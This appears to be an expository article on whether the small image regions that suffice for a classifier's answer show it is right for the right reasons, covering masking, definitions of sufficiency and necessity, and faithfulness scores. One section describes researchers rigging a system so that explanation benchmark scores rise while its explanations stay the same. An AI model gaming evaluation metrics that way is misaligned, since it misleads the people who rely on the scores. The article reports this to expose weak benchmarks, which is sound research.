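# Does the Fraction of an Image a Classifier Needs Show Whether It Is Right for the Right Reasons?

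## What a sufficient region is and what counts as a right reason

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "traffic light". Most are neural networks, which perform a long series of arithmetic operations using numbers adjusted during training on many labelled pictures. The input is a grid of pixels, each described by three numbers, for red, green and blue. The output is a number between 0 and 1 for each class. These numbers, called class probabilities, add up to 1. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. Answers given with a confidence of 0.9 are not necessarily right nine times in ten.

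One way to find out what in a picture led to a classifier's answer is to hide part of the picture and run the classifier again. The classifier often gives the same answer when very little is left. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) found in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* that less than 5% of a small photograph was enough on average. Researchers disagree about what the remaining part shows.

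A skin-cancer classifier illustrates the disagreement. Dermatologists often place a small ruler next to a lesion before photographing it. *CAMEO* (Attia and Mukherjee, 2026), a paper on correcting biased skin classifiers, explains that clinicians measure the lesions that worry them, so rulers appear more often beside malignant ones. Roberto Novoa, a dermatologist on the Stanford University team that published a skin-cancer classifier in 2017, said in Dermatology Times' *The artificial brain as doctor* that the algorithm was more likely to call a lesion cancer when the image contained a ruler, though he gave no figures.

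Carter and colleagues extended this case with a hypothetical in which everything except the ruler is hidden and the classifier still answers "melanoma" with high confidence. They did not run this test on the Stanford classifier, but the example is useful because nobody thinks a ruler is a sign of cancer.

### Hiding pixels and measuring what remains

A standard network needs a number at every pixel, so an experimenter who wants to remove the lesion and the skin around it has to replace those pixels with something else. This is called masking, and the replacement is called the fill value, or the baseline in many papers. Options include zero, the average colour of the dataset, a blurred copy of the original image, and content generated by another network.

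Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019) chose the average in *What made you do this?*, which introduced the method behind the ruler illustration, because they reasoned that an average input should not lead to any noteworthy decision. They also noticed that zeros changed the predictions more than averages did. However, many pipelines subtract the dataset's average before the image enters the network, and a zero inserted after that step is the same as the average.

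Once the fill value is fixed, the definition is short. Write x for the image, S for a set of its pixels, and x_S for the image that keeps its original values inside S and holds the fill value everywhere else. Write f(x_S) for the probability that the classifier gives to its original answer. Then S is a sufficient region if

f(x_S) ≥ τ

where τ, the confidence threshold, is a number the experimenter picks in advance. The pixels of S need not touch one another.

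The choice of threshold can decide whether a region counts as sufficient. Suppose a classifier gives the full photograph a score of 0.95 for melanoma and the ruler-only image 0.88. The overinterpretation paper used thresholds of 0.99 for small images and 0.9 for larger ones, and the ruler would fail both. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) uses a threshold of 90% of the original score, here 0.855, so the ruler would pass. In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) require only that the original class still score highest, so the ruler would pass there too. They acknowledge that the confidence can be very low under this rule.

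A whole photograph is trivially sufficient for its own answer if it clears the threshold, so the region of interest is a minimal sufficient region, which loses the answer if any part of it is removed. Papers call this a sufficient input subset (SIS), a minimal sufficient pixel set (MPS) or a minimal sufficient explanation (MSE or MSX). The fraction needed is the region's size divided by the size of the image. For example, a ruler of 14 by 180 pixels in a 224-by-224 photograph takes up 2,520 of 50,176 pixels, or about 5%.

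Checking that a region suffices takes one run of the classifier. Finding a minimal one is much harder, since the number of candidate sets doubles with every added pixel. The 2019 procedure of Carter and colleagues starts with the full image. It tries masking each remaining pixel in turn, permanently masks the one whose masking lowers the confidence least, and repeats this until no pixel is left. Then it restores the pixels in reverse order until the confidence reaches the threshold.

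On a 224-by-224 image, this would take more than a billion runs. Therefore, later tools remove pixels in batches or, like the one Kelly and colleagues used, start with large blocks and subdivide the ones that matter. These shortcuts do not guarantee finding the smallest sufficient region, so a reported fraction is best read as an upper limit on the fraction needed.

After the 2019 procedure finds a region, it masks that region out and searches the remaining pixels for another. It stops when those left no longer support the answer. One photograph can therefore yield several regions that do not overlap, such as the ruler and then the lesion.

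### Shortcuts and reliance

The ruler is an example of a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. Researchers call the link between such a cue and the label a spurious correlation. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to more challenging conditions. Cues that could serve as shortcuts are still common. *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (2026) lists ruler scale bars, surgical ink, hair and dark image borders among the defects of ISIC 2019, a standard public collection of skin-lesion photographs.

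A cue can be present in the data without affecting a given model's answers. Reliance is the degree to which changing the cue changes those answers, and the direct way to measure it is to change only the cue. Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021), in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, did this with a commercial melanoma classifier by digitally adding scale bars in six designs to images of 130 lesions (107 benign moles and 23 melanomas).

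Without a bar, the classifier correctly classified 87.9% of the benign moles as benign. With four of the six bar designs, that share fell to between 0% and 43.9%. The share of melanomas it detected did not change significantly. According to *Skin Deep Unlearning* (2021), Winkler and colleagues had also compared superimposed rulers with real ones and found no significant difference.

So this classifier relied on at least some scale bars. The experiment doesn't show whether it had learned to associate rulers with melanoma or only made errors because the pattern was unfamiliar. It also doesn't show whether a scale bar alone would have been sufficient, since the lesion was visible in every image.

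Searching the network's internal activity for traces of a cue is a poor substitute for this kind of test. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a network on skin images that never contained a certain artificial microscope-lens artefact, so the network could not have learned to rely on it. They then added the artefact to the audit images. A standard probe still assigned it up to 12% of the total importance, and the score rose as they made the artefact coincide more often with melanoma.

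### Faithful and plausible explanations

A region offered as an explanation can be judged on its faithfulness and its plausibility. Faithfulness, which some papers call fidelity, is how accurately the explanation describes what the model's answer depends on. Plausibility is how well it matches what people expect the reason to be. If a classifier relies on the ruler, a heat map that highlights the ruler is faithful but implausible. A heat map that highlights the lesion is plausible but unfaithful, and it is more dangerous because a doctor would find it reassuring.

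*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) measured how much a network's explanations can improve without a similar gain in accuracy. The researchers trained networks on pictures with built-in shortcuts and pushed the networks' explanations towards the object that was supposed to matter. The share of the explanation that fell on the object rose by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy when the shortcut no longer predicted the label rose by at most 1.6 points.

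### Right for the right reasons

The phrase "right for the right reasons" entered this literature in the title of a paper by Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017). They call a model accurate if most of its predictions are correct, but right for the right reasons only if the rules it has learned "generalize well and conform to domain experts' knowledge about the problem".

Accuracy alone cannot show whether a classifier is right for the right reasons, and Ross and colleagues built a tiny dataset to demonstrate this. Either of two rules separated its two classes perfectly, one based on the colours of the four corner pixels and the other on three pixels in the top row. Their network learned the corner rule every time. In another experiment, they put a small grey square in a corner of each picture of a handwritten digit. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training pictures but was random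 in the test pictures. The network's accuracy was 99.6% in training and 55% in the test, whereas the same kind of network reached 96% test accuracy on unaltered digits.

Their remedy was to constrain the explanations during training. An expert marks the pixels that should not matter, and the training procedure adds a penalty:

λ · Σ over n, d of ( A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ over k of log ŷ_nk )²

Here A_nd is 1 if the expert has marked pixel value d of image n and 0 otherwise, ŷ_nk is the predicted probability of class k, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The derivative measures how much a tiny change in the pixel value would change the outputs. Training therefore pushes the network towards ignoring what the expert has marked. When the corners were marked in the tiny dataset, the network switched to the top-row rule.

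A cue can meet one half of the definition but not the other. A classifier might use a sign of melanoma that no dermatologist has noticed and that holds in every clinic, and it seems harsh to call that a wrong reason. The ruler meets neither half. The practical questions are which cues the answer depends on and whether those cues would still go with the label somewhere else. A classifier that relies on rulers would raise many false alarms in a clinic that measures every lesion, because a ruler there carries no information about cancer, and it might miss melanomas in a clinic that never uses rulers.

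### From "these pixels suffice" to "these are the right grounds"

Someone who has found a sufficient region in a skin photograph could go on to make any of three claims, each more ambitious than the last:

1. These pixels suffice under this mask. With this fill value and this threshold, the masked image still gets the answer "melanoma".
2. The classifier relies on these pixels in the full photograph. If they change while the rest stays in view, its answers change.
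3. These pixels are the right grounds for the diagnosis. What they depict bears on the disease and would go on doing so in other clinics.

A single run of the classifier can establish that a region is sufficient, but not that the classifier relies on it. Carter and colleagues (2019) consider a function that returns the largest of several scores, each of which depends on a separate region. If one score depends on the ruler and another on the lesion, and both clear the threshold, then each region is sufficient, and removing either one alone doesn't change the answer. Neither region is therefore necessary, since a necessary region is a set of pixels whose removal changes the answer. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) reserves the term "complete explanation" for regions that are both sufficient and necessary.

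Masking cannot show whether a classifier relies on a region for the right reasons. To judge that, someone also has to know why rulers appear in the photographs and what happens in places where they appear for other reasons.

### Competing readings of a small fraction

Carter and colleagues, who invented the method, call a sufficient region a rationale and describe each one as enough justification "from the model's perspective". They prefer small regions because people can understand them more easily. They are careful to attribute the decision to the whole collection of non-overlapping regions, not to any single one. *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation* (2025) is less cautious. In one of its examples, about 2% of a photograph of an otter, mostly face and fur, is enough to keep the label. In another, the classifier is more confident when shown about 5% of the pixels than when shown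 the original image. The paper credits this to the removal of irrelevant background, but the mask itself could also have caused the rise.

By 2020 an overlapping group of researchers had come to treat small sufficient regions as a symptom of what they called overinterpretation. In the overinterpretation paper, Carter and colleagues object to classifiers being highly confident based on pixels in which people see nothing meaningful, and they presume that a model with larger sufficient regions is less prone to this. They accept that the region reveals what the classifier uses, but object that the classifier is using patterns that hold throughout a benchmark and may hold nowhere else, much as rulers can predict the diagnosis in a particular collection of skin photographs.

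Others suspect that the fraction has more to do with the masking. A photograph with 95% of its pixels blanked is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the images the classifier was trained on, and a tiny region can emerge only if the classifier keeps its answer through a long series of such images. Kelly and colleagues, who compared 15 models, therefore suggest that the size of the region indicates how robust a model is to such images, which would make a small fraction a good sign. But they also write that very small regions may indicate overfitting, and their measurements do not show which interpretation is correct.

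There is some evidence that masks contribute to the answer. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) describes convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier, whose answers seemed to come from the pattern of the mask rather than the visible pixels. In *Back to the Baseline* (2025), a network classified some common fill values with high confidence even without a photograph.

More than one of these readings may hold for the same classifier, but they lead to different predictions. If a small region isolates the classifier's reason, altering that region in the full photograph should change the answer, and repeating the search with another sensible fill value should find roughly the same pixels. If a small region is a sign of a fault, classifiers with small regions should do worse wherever the correlations in their training data no longer hold. If a small region reflects tolerance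 of masked images, the fraction should change with the fill value and with the amount of masking in training, even when the classifier relies on the same cues.

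## What follows logically from a region being sufficient

At least four definitions of a sufficient region are in use, including the threshold test of Carter and colleagues. They differ in what values the hidden pixels may take and in how closely the output must match the original.

### Four definitions of sufficiency

Write x(S, z) for an image that keeps the pixels of x inside the region S and holds some other content z everywhere else. As before, f is the probability of the original answer. Let c be the class with the highest probability. The region S is then sufficient if:

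1. f(x(S, z)) ≥ τ for one chosen fill value z (confidence above a threshold)
2. c(x(S, z)) = c(x) for one chosen fill value z (same answer against one fill value)
3. c(x(S, z)) = c(x) for every possible z (same answer for every filling)
4. c(x(S, z)) = c(x) with probability at least p, when z varies as it does in real data that share the pixels in S (same answer for likely fillings)

In *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026) require only that the classifier give the same answer when the rest of the image is filled with one set value, whatever its confidence. In work that applies formal logic to classifiers, a minimal region that keeps the answer the same for every possible filling is called an abductive explanation, or prime implicant. Fernandes and Rocha (2026), in *Concisely Explaining the Doubt*, compute such explanations for linear models, which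 add up weighted inputs. Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021), in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, require only that the answer is likely to stay the same, and call the chance that it does the same-decision probability.

Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, define an explanation relative to a set of contexts, which whoever asks for the explanation may restrict. Using one fill value gives a very small set, and using all possible fillings gives the largest. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, prove that with the largest set this definition is equivalent to that of an abductive explanation.

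An image of four pixels is enough to see how much the choice matters. Each pixel is dark (0) or bright (1), and the classifier answers "yes" if the score

3x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃ − 2x₄

is above 0. In the image at hand, pixels 1 and 2 are bright and pixels 3 and 4 are dark, so the score is 4. The usual conversion from scores to probabilities turns this into a confidence of 0.98.

| Definition | Minimal sufficient regions | Smallest fraction |
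|---|---|---|
| Confidence of at least 0.9, dark fill | {1} | 25% |
| Confidence of at least 0.98, dark fill | {1, 2} | 50% |
| Same answer, dark fill | {1} and {2} | 25% |
| Same answer, bright fill | {3} and {4} | 25% |
| Same answer for every filling | {1, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 3, 4} | 50% |

Under the likely-fillings definition, the result depends on the data. When pixel 1 alone is fixed, the answer changes only if pixels 3 and 4 are both bright. If that happens in 4% of the images in which pixel 1 is bright, the answer stays the same with probability 0.96, and a quarter of the image is again enough.

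For the same classifier and image, the dark fill and the bright fill produce regions with no pixel in common. A pixel that already has the fill value can never belong to a minimal region, because masking it changes nothing. A search that fills with black therefore cannot reveal that a classifier relies on something being black. Wang and colleagues don't use a fixed fill, and when they explained a classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 5s, their regions included black pixels where the other digit would have had ink.

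A region that keeps the answer for every filling also keeps it for any particular fill value, so it must contain a minimal sufficient region for that value. The smallest region under the strict definition can therefore never be smaller than the smallest one under a single fill. (One lemma in Kelly and Chockler has this inclusion the other way round, apparently by mistake.)

Wang and colleagues measured the gap between guaranteeing a classifier's answer and making it likely. On Adult, a dataset of personal records with 11 features after they had removed three, guaranteeing the answer for every filling took 39% of the features on average, whereas 18% gave an average same-decision probability of 0.95. On handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels, ten well-chosen pixels (1.3%) gave about 0.99. The models were decision forests and the data were very simple, so the figures are weak evidence about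 photographs, but the gap should be wider there. The researchers expect it to grow with the number of features and the complexity of the model.

In practice they do not search for the highest same-decision probability, which is very hard to compute. They maximise the expected prediction EP, the classifier's average output over the likely fillings. This still gives a guarantee, because

same-decision probability > (EP − T) / (U − T)

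where T is the output above which the classifier answers "yes" and U is the highest output possible once S is fixed. With EP = 0.9, T = 0.5 and U = 1, the answer survives in more than 80% of cases.

Under definitions that use one fill value, if the classifier gives the fully masked image the same answer as the original, the minimal sufficient region is empty and the fraction needed is zero. This happens, for example, when a tumour detector answers "no tumour" for both a scan and a blank image. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* accordingly treats sufficient regions as less informative for negative findings and looks for small changes that would turn the answer into "tumour".

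### An object, a background and a tag

Suppose a photograph shows a cow in a field. The cow covers 20% of the image, the field 75%, and a printed tag in the corner 5%. For simplicity, assume that each part is either fully visible or fully masked, and that the fill value alone doesn't make the classifier answer "cow".

A tag-reading classifier, which answers "cow" whenever the tag is visible, needs 5% of this image. An object-reading classifier needs 20%, and a background-reading classifier needs 75%. If the cow is the only right reason for the answer, the classifier that uses it needs a region between the sizes needed by the two that use wrong reasons. A rule that flags small regions as suspect would catch the tag-reading classifier but miss the background-reading one, and a rule that flags large regions would do the opposite. The order also depends on the photograph. In a close-up where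 the cow fills 80% of the frame, the object-reading classifier would need the largest region of the three.

The region's location would distinguish these three classifiers, but it fails with a fourth, which answers "cow" if the cow or the tag is visible. The cow alone is sufficient, and a search that returned it would be reassuring. Yet the same classifier would call a sheep a cow if someone put the tag on the sheep's photograph. Stricter definitions don't help, because if the cow is kept, the classifier answers "cow" however the other 80% of the image is filled, which makes the cow an abductive explanation as well.

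The likely-fillings definition can also make a classifier that ignores the tag appear to rely on it. Suppose 96% of the photographs with the tag contain a cow. If we keep the tag and fill in the rest of the image according to the data distribution, 96% of the fillings will contain a cow. The classifier that uses only the object will then answer "cow" 96% of the time, so the tag counts as sufficient at a required probability of 0.95. This happens because the fillings reproduce the correlation between tags and cows in the data. Requiring the same answer for every filling avoids this error, because some fillings contain no cow.

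### Necessary and complete regions

A different test, which masks the cow and leaves everything else, shows that the cow is not necessary for the cow-or-tag classifier's answer. The answer stays "cow", so something else in the photograph must be sufficient for it.

A necessary region is minimal if masking only part of it never changes the answer. Kelly and Chockler define a complete region as one that is both sufficient and necessary, with no smaller part that is both. The table applies the three definitions to the cow photograph and adds a classifier that answers "cow" only if the cow and the tag are both visible.

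| Visible parts that produce "cow" | Minimal sufficient regions | Minimal necessary regions | Complete region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | Tag (5%) | Tag (5%) | Tag (5%) |
| Cow | Cow (20%) | Cow (20%) | Cow (20%) |
| Field | Field (75%) | Field (75%) | Field (75%) |
| Cow or tag | Cow (20%), tag (5%) | Cow with tag (25%) | Cow with tag (25%) |
| Cow and tag | Cow with tag (25%) | Cow (20%), tag (5%) | Cow with tag (25%) |

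Requiring the region to be complete reveals the tag, which the cow region alone did not. However, the complete region is the same whether the classifier needs both cues or either one is enough. The cow-or-tag classifier would mislabel a tagged sheep, whereas the cow-and-tag classifier would miss every cow without a tag. To distinguish the two, we also need the minimal sufficient or the minimal necessary regions.

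Each of these tests involves masking parts of a single photograph, so none can reveal that a classifier relies on a cue that isn't in that photograph. If the photograph has no tag, the cow is sufficient, necessary and complete for the cow-or-tag classifier, just as it would be for a classifier that only recognises cows.

Some definitions of explanation already include a weak form of necessity. Chockler and Halpern require at least part of the region to belong to an actual cause of the answer. In one of their examples, two arsonists each drop a match in a forest so dry that one match is enough to burn it. Neither match is a cause by itself, since the forest would have burned without it. The two together are a cause, because changing both would have saved the forest, and each match is part of that cause. The cow passes this test in the same way, because the cow and the tag together are a cause.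 Chockler and Halpern also prove that this requirement follows from sufficiency and minimality under assumptions commonly made for images, chiefly that changing one pixel does not change the others. Under those assumptions, adding the requirement does not help expose the tag.

When a classifier is monotonic, meaning that revealing more of the original image never makes it lose the answer, every sufficient region overlaps every necessary one. If a sufficient region S and a necessary region N did not overlap, masking only N would leave all of S visible, so the answer would have to stay the same. But the answer would also have to change because N is necessary, which is a contradiction.

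Real image classifiers are not monotonic. Kelly and Chockler show a photograph that ResNet50, a standard network, labels "ladybug", and a small region of it that suffices for this label. Restoring at most 20 more pixels changes the answer to "eft", a young newt, and restoring the whole photograph changes it back to "ladybug". A sufficient region and a necessary region can therefore lie in separate parts of an image. We can also infer little from a sufficient region about how the classifier will label the full photograph, since restoring a few more pixels can change the answer.

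Kelly and Chockler then measured how large the different kinds of region are. They used three standard networks, a fill value of zero, and three public image collections, including about 4,000 photographs from ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes. Sufficient regions averaged 2,173 pixels, about 4% of the image. Regions they call 1-complete, which are complete and also reproduce the original confidence, averaged about 53%.

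These results do not show that the networks use half of each image, because the search for a 1-complete region has to match the original confidence to four decimal places, and some of the pixels it adds lower the confidence. In a photograph of a washbasin, ResNet50's confidence was 0.6. The sufficient region kept the label with a confidence of only 0.04, below any of the usual thresholds. A larger complete region raised it to about 0.76, and getting back to 0.6 took 82% of the image. The regions are also approximate and were tested against a single fill value, so the proven equivalence with abductive explanations does not extend to them.

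The pixels left after masking a complete region can be as informative as the region itself. Without their complete regions, the washbasin was classified as a "toilet seat" and the ladybug as a "leaf beetle". In a photograph of a colobus monkey, masking an area around the muzzle changed the answer to "guenon", another monkey. The classifier needed the muzzle to distinguish between the two kinds of monkey, but other pixels were enough to identify the animal as a monkey. Whether a region is necessary therefore depends partly on which other classes the classifier can choose from.

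### Several minimal regions in one image

The cow-or-tag classifier has two minimal sufficient regions, the cow and the tag. Neither contains anything superfluous, but only the tag is the smallest. A search that masks the tag first will end with the cow and return a fraction of 20%, while one that masks the cow first will end with the tag and return 5%. Under the every-filling definition, the four-pixel image also has a minimal sufficient region that isn't the smallest, since {2, 3, 4} is minimal but {1, 3} is smaller and also sufficient.

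The number of minimal regions can grow quickly. If a classifier needs any two of six patches, each of the 15 possible pairs is a minimal sufficient region. Carter and colleagues' procedure returns regions that do not overlap, so it would find at most three of these pairs.

*The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this problem with simple text classifiers whose rules are fully known. One scores the taste of a beer from the review "Tastes good, refreshing." Either "tastes" and "good" or "tastes" and "refreshing" is enough for the score. The non-overlapping search finds one pair and misses the other, because both contain "tastes". Many other methods return only one subset by design.

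A backup cue can also stay hidden when it is slightly weaker than the main one. Another of their classifiers gives a film review a score of 0.9 if it contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 for "nice", otherwise 0.6 for "good", and otherwise 0. A review that calls a film both good and nice scores 0.7, and the only minimal sufficient subset is "nice". Without that word, the review would still score 0.6 because of "good". Similarly, a tag in an image might give "cow" a confidence of 0.85 when the threshold is 0.9. The search would never report the tag, although it could still decide the answer in a photograph of a sheep.

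A minimal sufficient subset also omits evidence that cancels out. In a third example, a reviewer praises a beer's appearance and smell but complains about its taste. The classifier adds up all three judgements, and those about smell and taste cancel exactly, so the minimal sufficient subset contains only the words about appearance.

Camburu and colleagues compare these subsets with Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over all possible combinations of the other features. Shapley values reveal the backup word "good", but they can't show whether the classifier needs both words or can use either one alone. The complete region of the cow and the tag has the same limitation. The researchers suggest using both kinds of explanation together.

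Some minimal sufficient subsets exist only because of the masking. Given the review "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing", the taste classifier attaches each word of praise to the nearest aspect of the beer. With "smell" masked, the second "amazing" attaches to "tastes", and those two words together are enough for the score. In the unmasked review, the second "amazing" has no influence on the taste score. The sufficient subset therefore gives a false account of a classifier whose rules are known. Encoding explanations, in which the choice of features itself reveals the label, are a further problem.

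Photographs also have several sufficient regions. Chockler and colleagues extracted four separate regions from one photograph of a starfish, each sufficient for the label "starfish". In a photograph of a bus, the rear tyre was sufficient alone, but the front tyre was sufficient only with a small piece of the rear one. The group's earlier paper, *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2023), is about finding more than one such region per image.

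A common way of scoring explanations is to delete the highest-ranked pixels and treat a rapid loss of the classifier's confidence as a sign of quality. Chockler and colleagues object that confidence should fall slowly when an image contains several sufficient regions, because the others remain after the first is deleted. They argue that the score then reflects the image and the classifier more than the explanation.

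### What a search can guarantee

Finding an exact minimal region is intractable in general. Chockler and colleagues relate their definition to an older definition from the theory of causation and conclude that the problem is DP-complete. DP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose answer is yes only when two conditions both hold, one that an example can prove and one that a counterexample can refute. A DP-complete problem is as hard as any in the class, and all known exact methods take time that can grow exponentially with the number of pixels.

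Kelly and Chockler give a different result, co-NP-completeness, for the definition with one fill value. Their result seems to fit that definition better, because a single run of the classifier settles whether a region is sufficient. The only hard part is showing that no smaller region inside it is also sufficient, and finding one such region would disprove that. Both results have the same practical consequence.

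One computationally feasible substitute is to check that removing any single unit makes the classifier lose the answer. Khadka, Kacker and colleagues (2026), in *DD-CAM*, call a set that passes this check 1-minimal. A 1-minimal set is also minimal if the classifier is monotonic, but otherwise it may not be. Suppose a classifier gives the answer when it has pixels a, b and c, loses it with any two of them, and gives it again with a alone. The set {a, b, c} is 1-minimal but not minimal, because a alone is sufficient. The ladybug photograph suggests that such cases occur in practice.

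For linear models, even the smallest region is easy to find. Fernandes and Rocha start with the worst score that any filling could produce and calculate how much fixing each feature would raise it. They then fix the features with the largest gains until the worst score is above 0. In the four-pixel image, the worst score is −4, and fixing pixel 1 raises it by 3, pixel 2 by 1, and pixels 3 and 4 by 2 each. Fixing pixel 1 and then either pixel 3 or 4 is therefore enough, and no smaller set can work. The method relies on each feature contributing separately to the score, which is not true of pixels in a deep network.

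Searches on deep networks only approximate the smallest sufficient region. Chockler and colleagues' tool, ReX, ranks the pixels and adds them, highest first, until the classifier gives its original answer again. The researchers describe the resulting regions as very close to minimal, but no exact minimum is available for a full-size photograph to compare them with.

They did compare ReX with other ways of ranking the pixels, and the differences were large. The network (ResNet50), the ImageNet photographs and the rule for adding pixels were the same in each case:

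| Method used to rank the pixels | Average size of the sufficient region |
|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% |
| LIME | 6.5% |
| RISE | 10.3% |
| Integrated gradients | 40.6% |
| KernelSHAP | 66.9% |

The 67% figure reflects a poor ranking, since the same network needs at most 3.3% on average. Fractions are therefore not comparable between studies that used different search tools, even if they used the same definition and fill value.

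### Internal features in place of pixels

A sufficient set can be made of units other than pixels. DD-CAM masks parts of the network's internal activity near the output. In convolutional networks, these parts are feature maps, grids of numbers that record where a learned pattern occurs. In vision transformers, they are patch tokens, lists of numbers that each represent one patch of the image. DD-CAM removes a unit by setting it to zero, and Khadka and colleagues argue that zero represents a missing unit more naturally than any colour represents a missing pixel.

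The search comes from software debugging, where programmers use it to reduce an input that crashes a program to the part that causes the crash. It splits the units into groups, discards any group whose removal leaves the answer unchanged, and tries smaller groups when it can't discard any more. If only units 2 and 4 out of eight matter, it first discards units 5 to 8 together, then 1 and 3 one at a time. The result is 1-minimal, meaning that removing any single remaining unit would change the answer. If there are several such sets, the search returns one.

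DD-CAM then turns the selected units into a heat map over the image. On 1,000 chest X-rays, Khadka and colleagues compared the highlighted areas with boxes radiologists had drawn around the abnormality. The overlap score (shared area divided by combined area) was 0.26, against 0.18 for the best of seven similar methods. On average, only 31% of the highlighted area lay inside the boxes. The comparison measures plausibility, because the boxes show where the disease is and the network may have used something else.

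A sufficient set of internal units also doesn't necessarily correspond to a sufficient region of the image. By the last layers, each unit depends on a wide area of the photograph, so the pixels under the bright part of the heat map might not produce the answer if everything else were masked. The problem is greater in transformers, where patch tokens have exchanged information in every earlier layer. DD-CAM also always keeps one more token, which collects information from the whole image for the final decision. Ten patch tokens out of 196 would be about 5% of the tokens, but the network would still have processed every pixel to produce them.

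## Why a sufficient region can be an unfaithful explanation

Anyone who offers a sufficient region as an explanation is claiming that the classifier also relied on that region in the full photograph. Much of the research on checking this claim uses text classifiers, where the explanation is a few highlighted words instead of a region, but its definitions apply equally to pixels.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores

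The two standard scores come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for text classifiers that highlight words as their reasons. They point out that comparing the highlights with words people have marked measures plausibility and leaves open whether the classifier relied on them. Their scores measure changes in the classifier's confidence instead. Write x_S, as before, for the image that keeps only the region S, and x_−S for the image in which only S is masked. Then

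sufficiency = f(x) − f(x_S)

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x_−S)

The sufficiency score is the confidence the classifier loses when only the region is kept, so a low score is good. Comprehensiveness is the confidence it loses when the region is removed. According to *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), a faithful explanation should have low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness.

Suppose the skin classifier's confidence in melanoma is 0.95 for the full photograph, 0.88 for the ruler alone and 0.30 for the photograph with the ruler masked. The ruler's sufficiency score is 0.07 and its comprehensiveness is 0.65, which suggests that the classifier relies heavily on the ruler. If the lesion alone is also enough for the classifier to predict melanoma, masking the ruler might lower the confidence only to 0.93. Comprehensiveness would then be 0.02, while the sufficiency score would still be 0.07.

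The scores are graded versions of the tests for sufficient and necessary regions and fail in the same cases, so a comprehensiveness of 0.02 doesn't show that the ruler is harmless. The scores are also only comparable between regions of similar size, because the whole image always has a sufficiency score of zero and usually has high comprehensiveness.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) say that a faithful explanation should reflect the model's "true reasoning process". There is no agreed formula for this, so the two scores are proxies. Both depend on how the classifier responds to masked images, which it may treat differently from whole ones.

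### Raising the scores without better explanations

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, exploited this dependence. They trained a detector to distinguish complete film reviews, the highlighted words alone, and reviews without their highlighted words, and placed it in front of an ordinary classifier.

The system passed complete reviews to the classifier as usual. When the detector recognised highlighted words alone, the system reported a confidence of 1 in the label that went with them. When it recognised a review without its highlights, the system reported a confidence of 0 in that label. The predictions and explanations for complete reviews therefore stayed the same, but the scores rose sharply. In the table, the sum is the comprehensiveness score minus the sufficiency score, so higher is better and 1 is the maximum.

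| How the highlighted words were chosen | Comprehensiveness, before and after | Sum of both scores, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.18 → 0.89 | 0.07 → 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 → 0.83 | 0.18 → 0.74 |
| LIME | 0.38 → 0.82 | 0.37 → 0.82 |
| At random | 0.01 → 0.65 | −0.05 → 0.77 |

Each explanation consisted of 10% of a review's words. Before the manipulation, the classifier's average confidence was 86% with only those words and 78% without them, so the reviews contained plenty of other evidence for the same label. After the manipulation, words picked at random scored better than any of the real methods had before it.

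This was a deliberate trick, and it gives no reason to think that ordinary classifiers behave this way. It does show that an explanation can score well even if it has nothing to do with how the classifier handles complete inputs. An image classifier could probably be rigged in the same way, because a photograph with most of its pixels set to grey is easy to tell from a complete one.

### Encoding explanations

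Another problem arises from how the region is chosen. The program that chooses it has access to the whole image, so the choice can convey information that the chosen pixels do not contain. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, made this idea precise. They treat an explanation as a pair, consisting of the set S that the program selected and the values a of the inputs in S. Let y be the label, and let E_S be 1 if the program selected S and 0 if it selected anything else. The explanation is encoding if, for some explanations that occur with a probability above zero,

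y depends on E_S even when x_S = a is known.

An explanation encodes the label if learning that the program picked the pixels S changes the odds of the label for someone who already knows the values of those pixels. This requires that the values in S don't already determine whether the program would pick S, and that its choice of S carries extra information about the label. So a program that always shows the same pixels cannot encode anything. The definition covers explanations of data, where y is the true label, and explanations of a model, where y is the model's answer.

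Puli and colleagues distinguish three types of encoding:

- In position-based encoding, the location of the selected input gives away the label. For example, an explainer might show one background pixel on the right for every dog and one on the left for every cat. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found something similar with handwritten digits, where some explainers selected a single black background pixel and that choice predicted the digit more than 90% of the time.
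- In prediction-based encoding, the explainer works out the label from the whole input and then shows whichever part most suggests that label by itself. Given "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great", it might show "terrible", although the word describes the day. An image explainer might likewise recognise the cow but show the grass.
- In marginal encoding, one input determines which other input matters, and the explainer shows only the latter. For a patient with chest pain, an abnormal level of troponin, a marker of heart injury, makes a heart scan informative, whereas a normal level makes a chest X-ray more useful. An explanation that shows only the scan or the X-ray hides the blood test that made it relevant.

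A search for a small sufficient region somewhat resembles prediction-based encoding. The search starts from the classifier's answer and looks for the few pixels that best support it.

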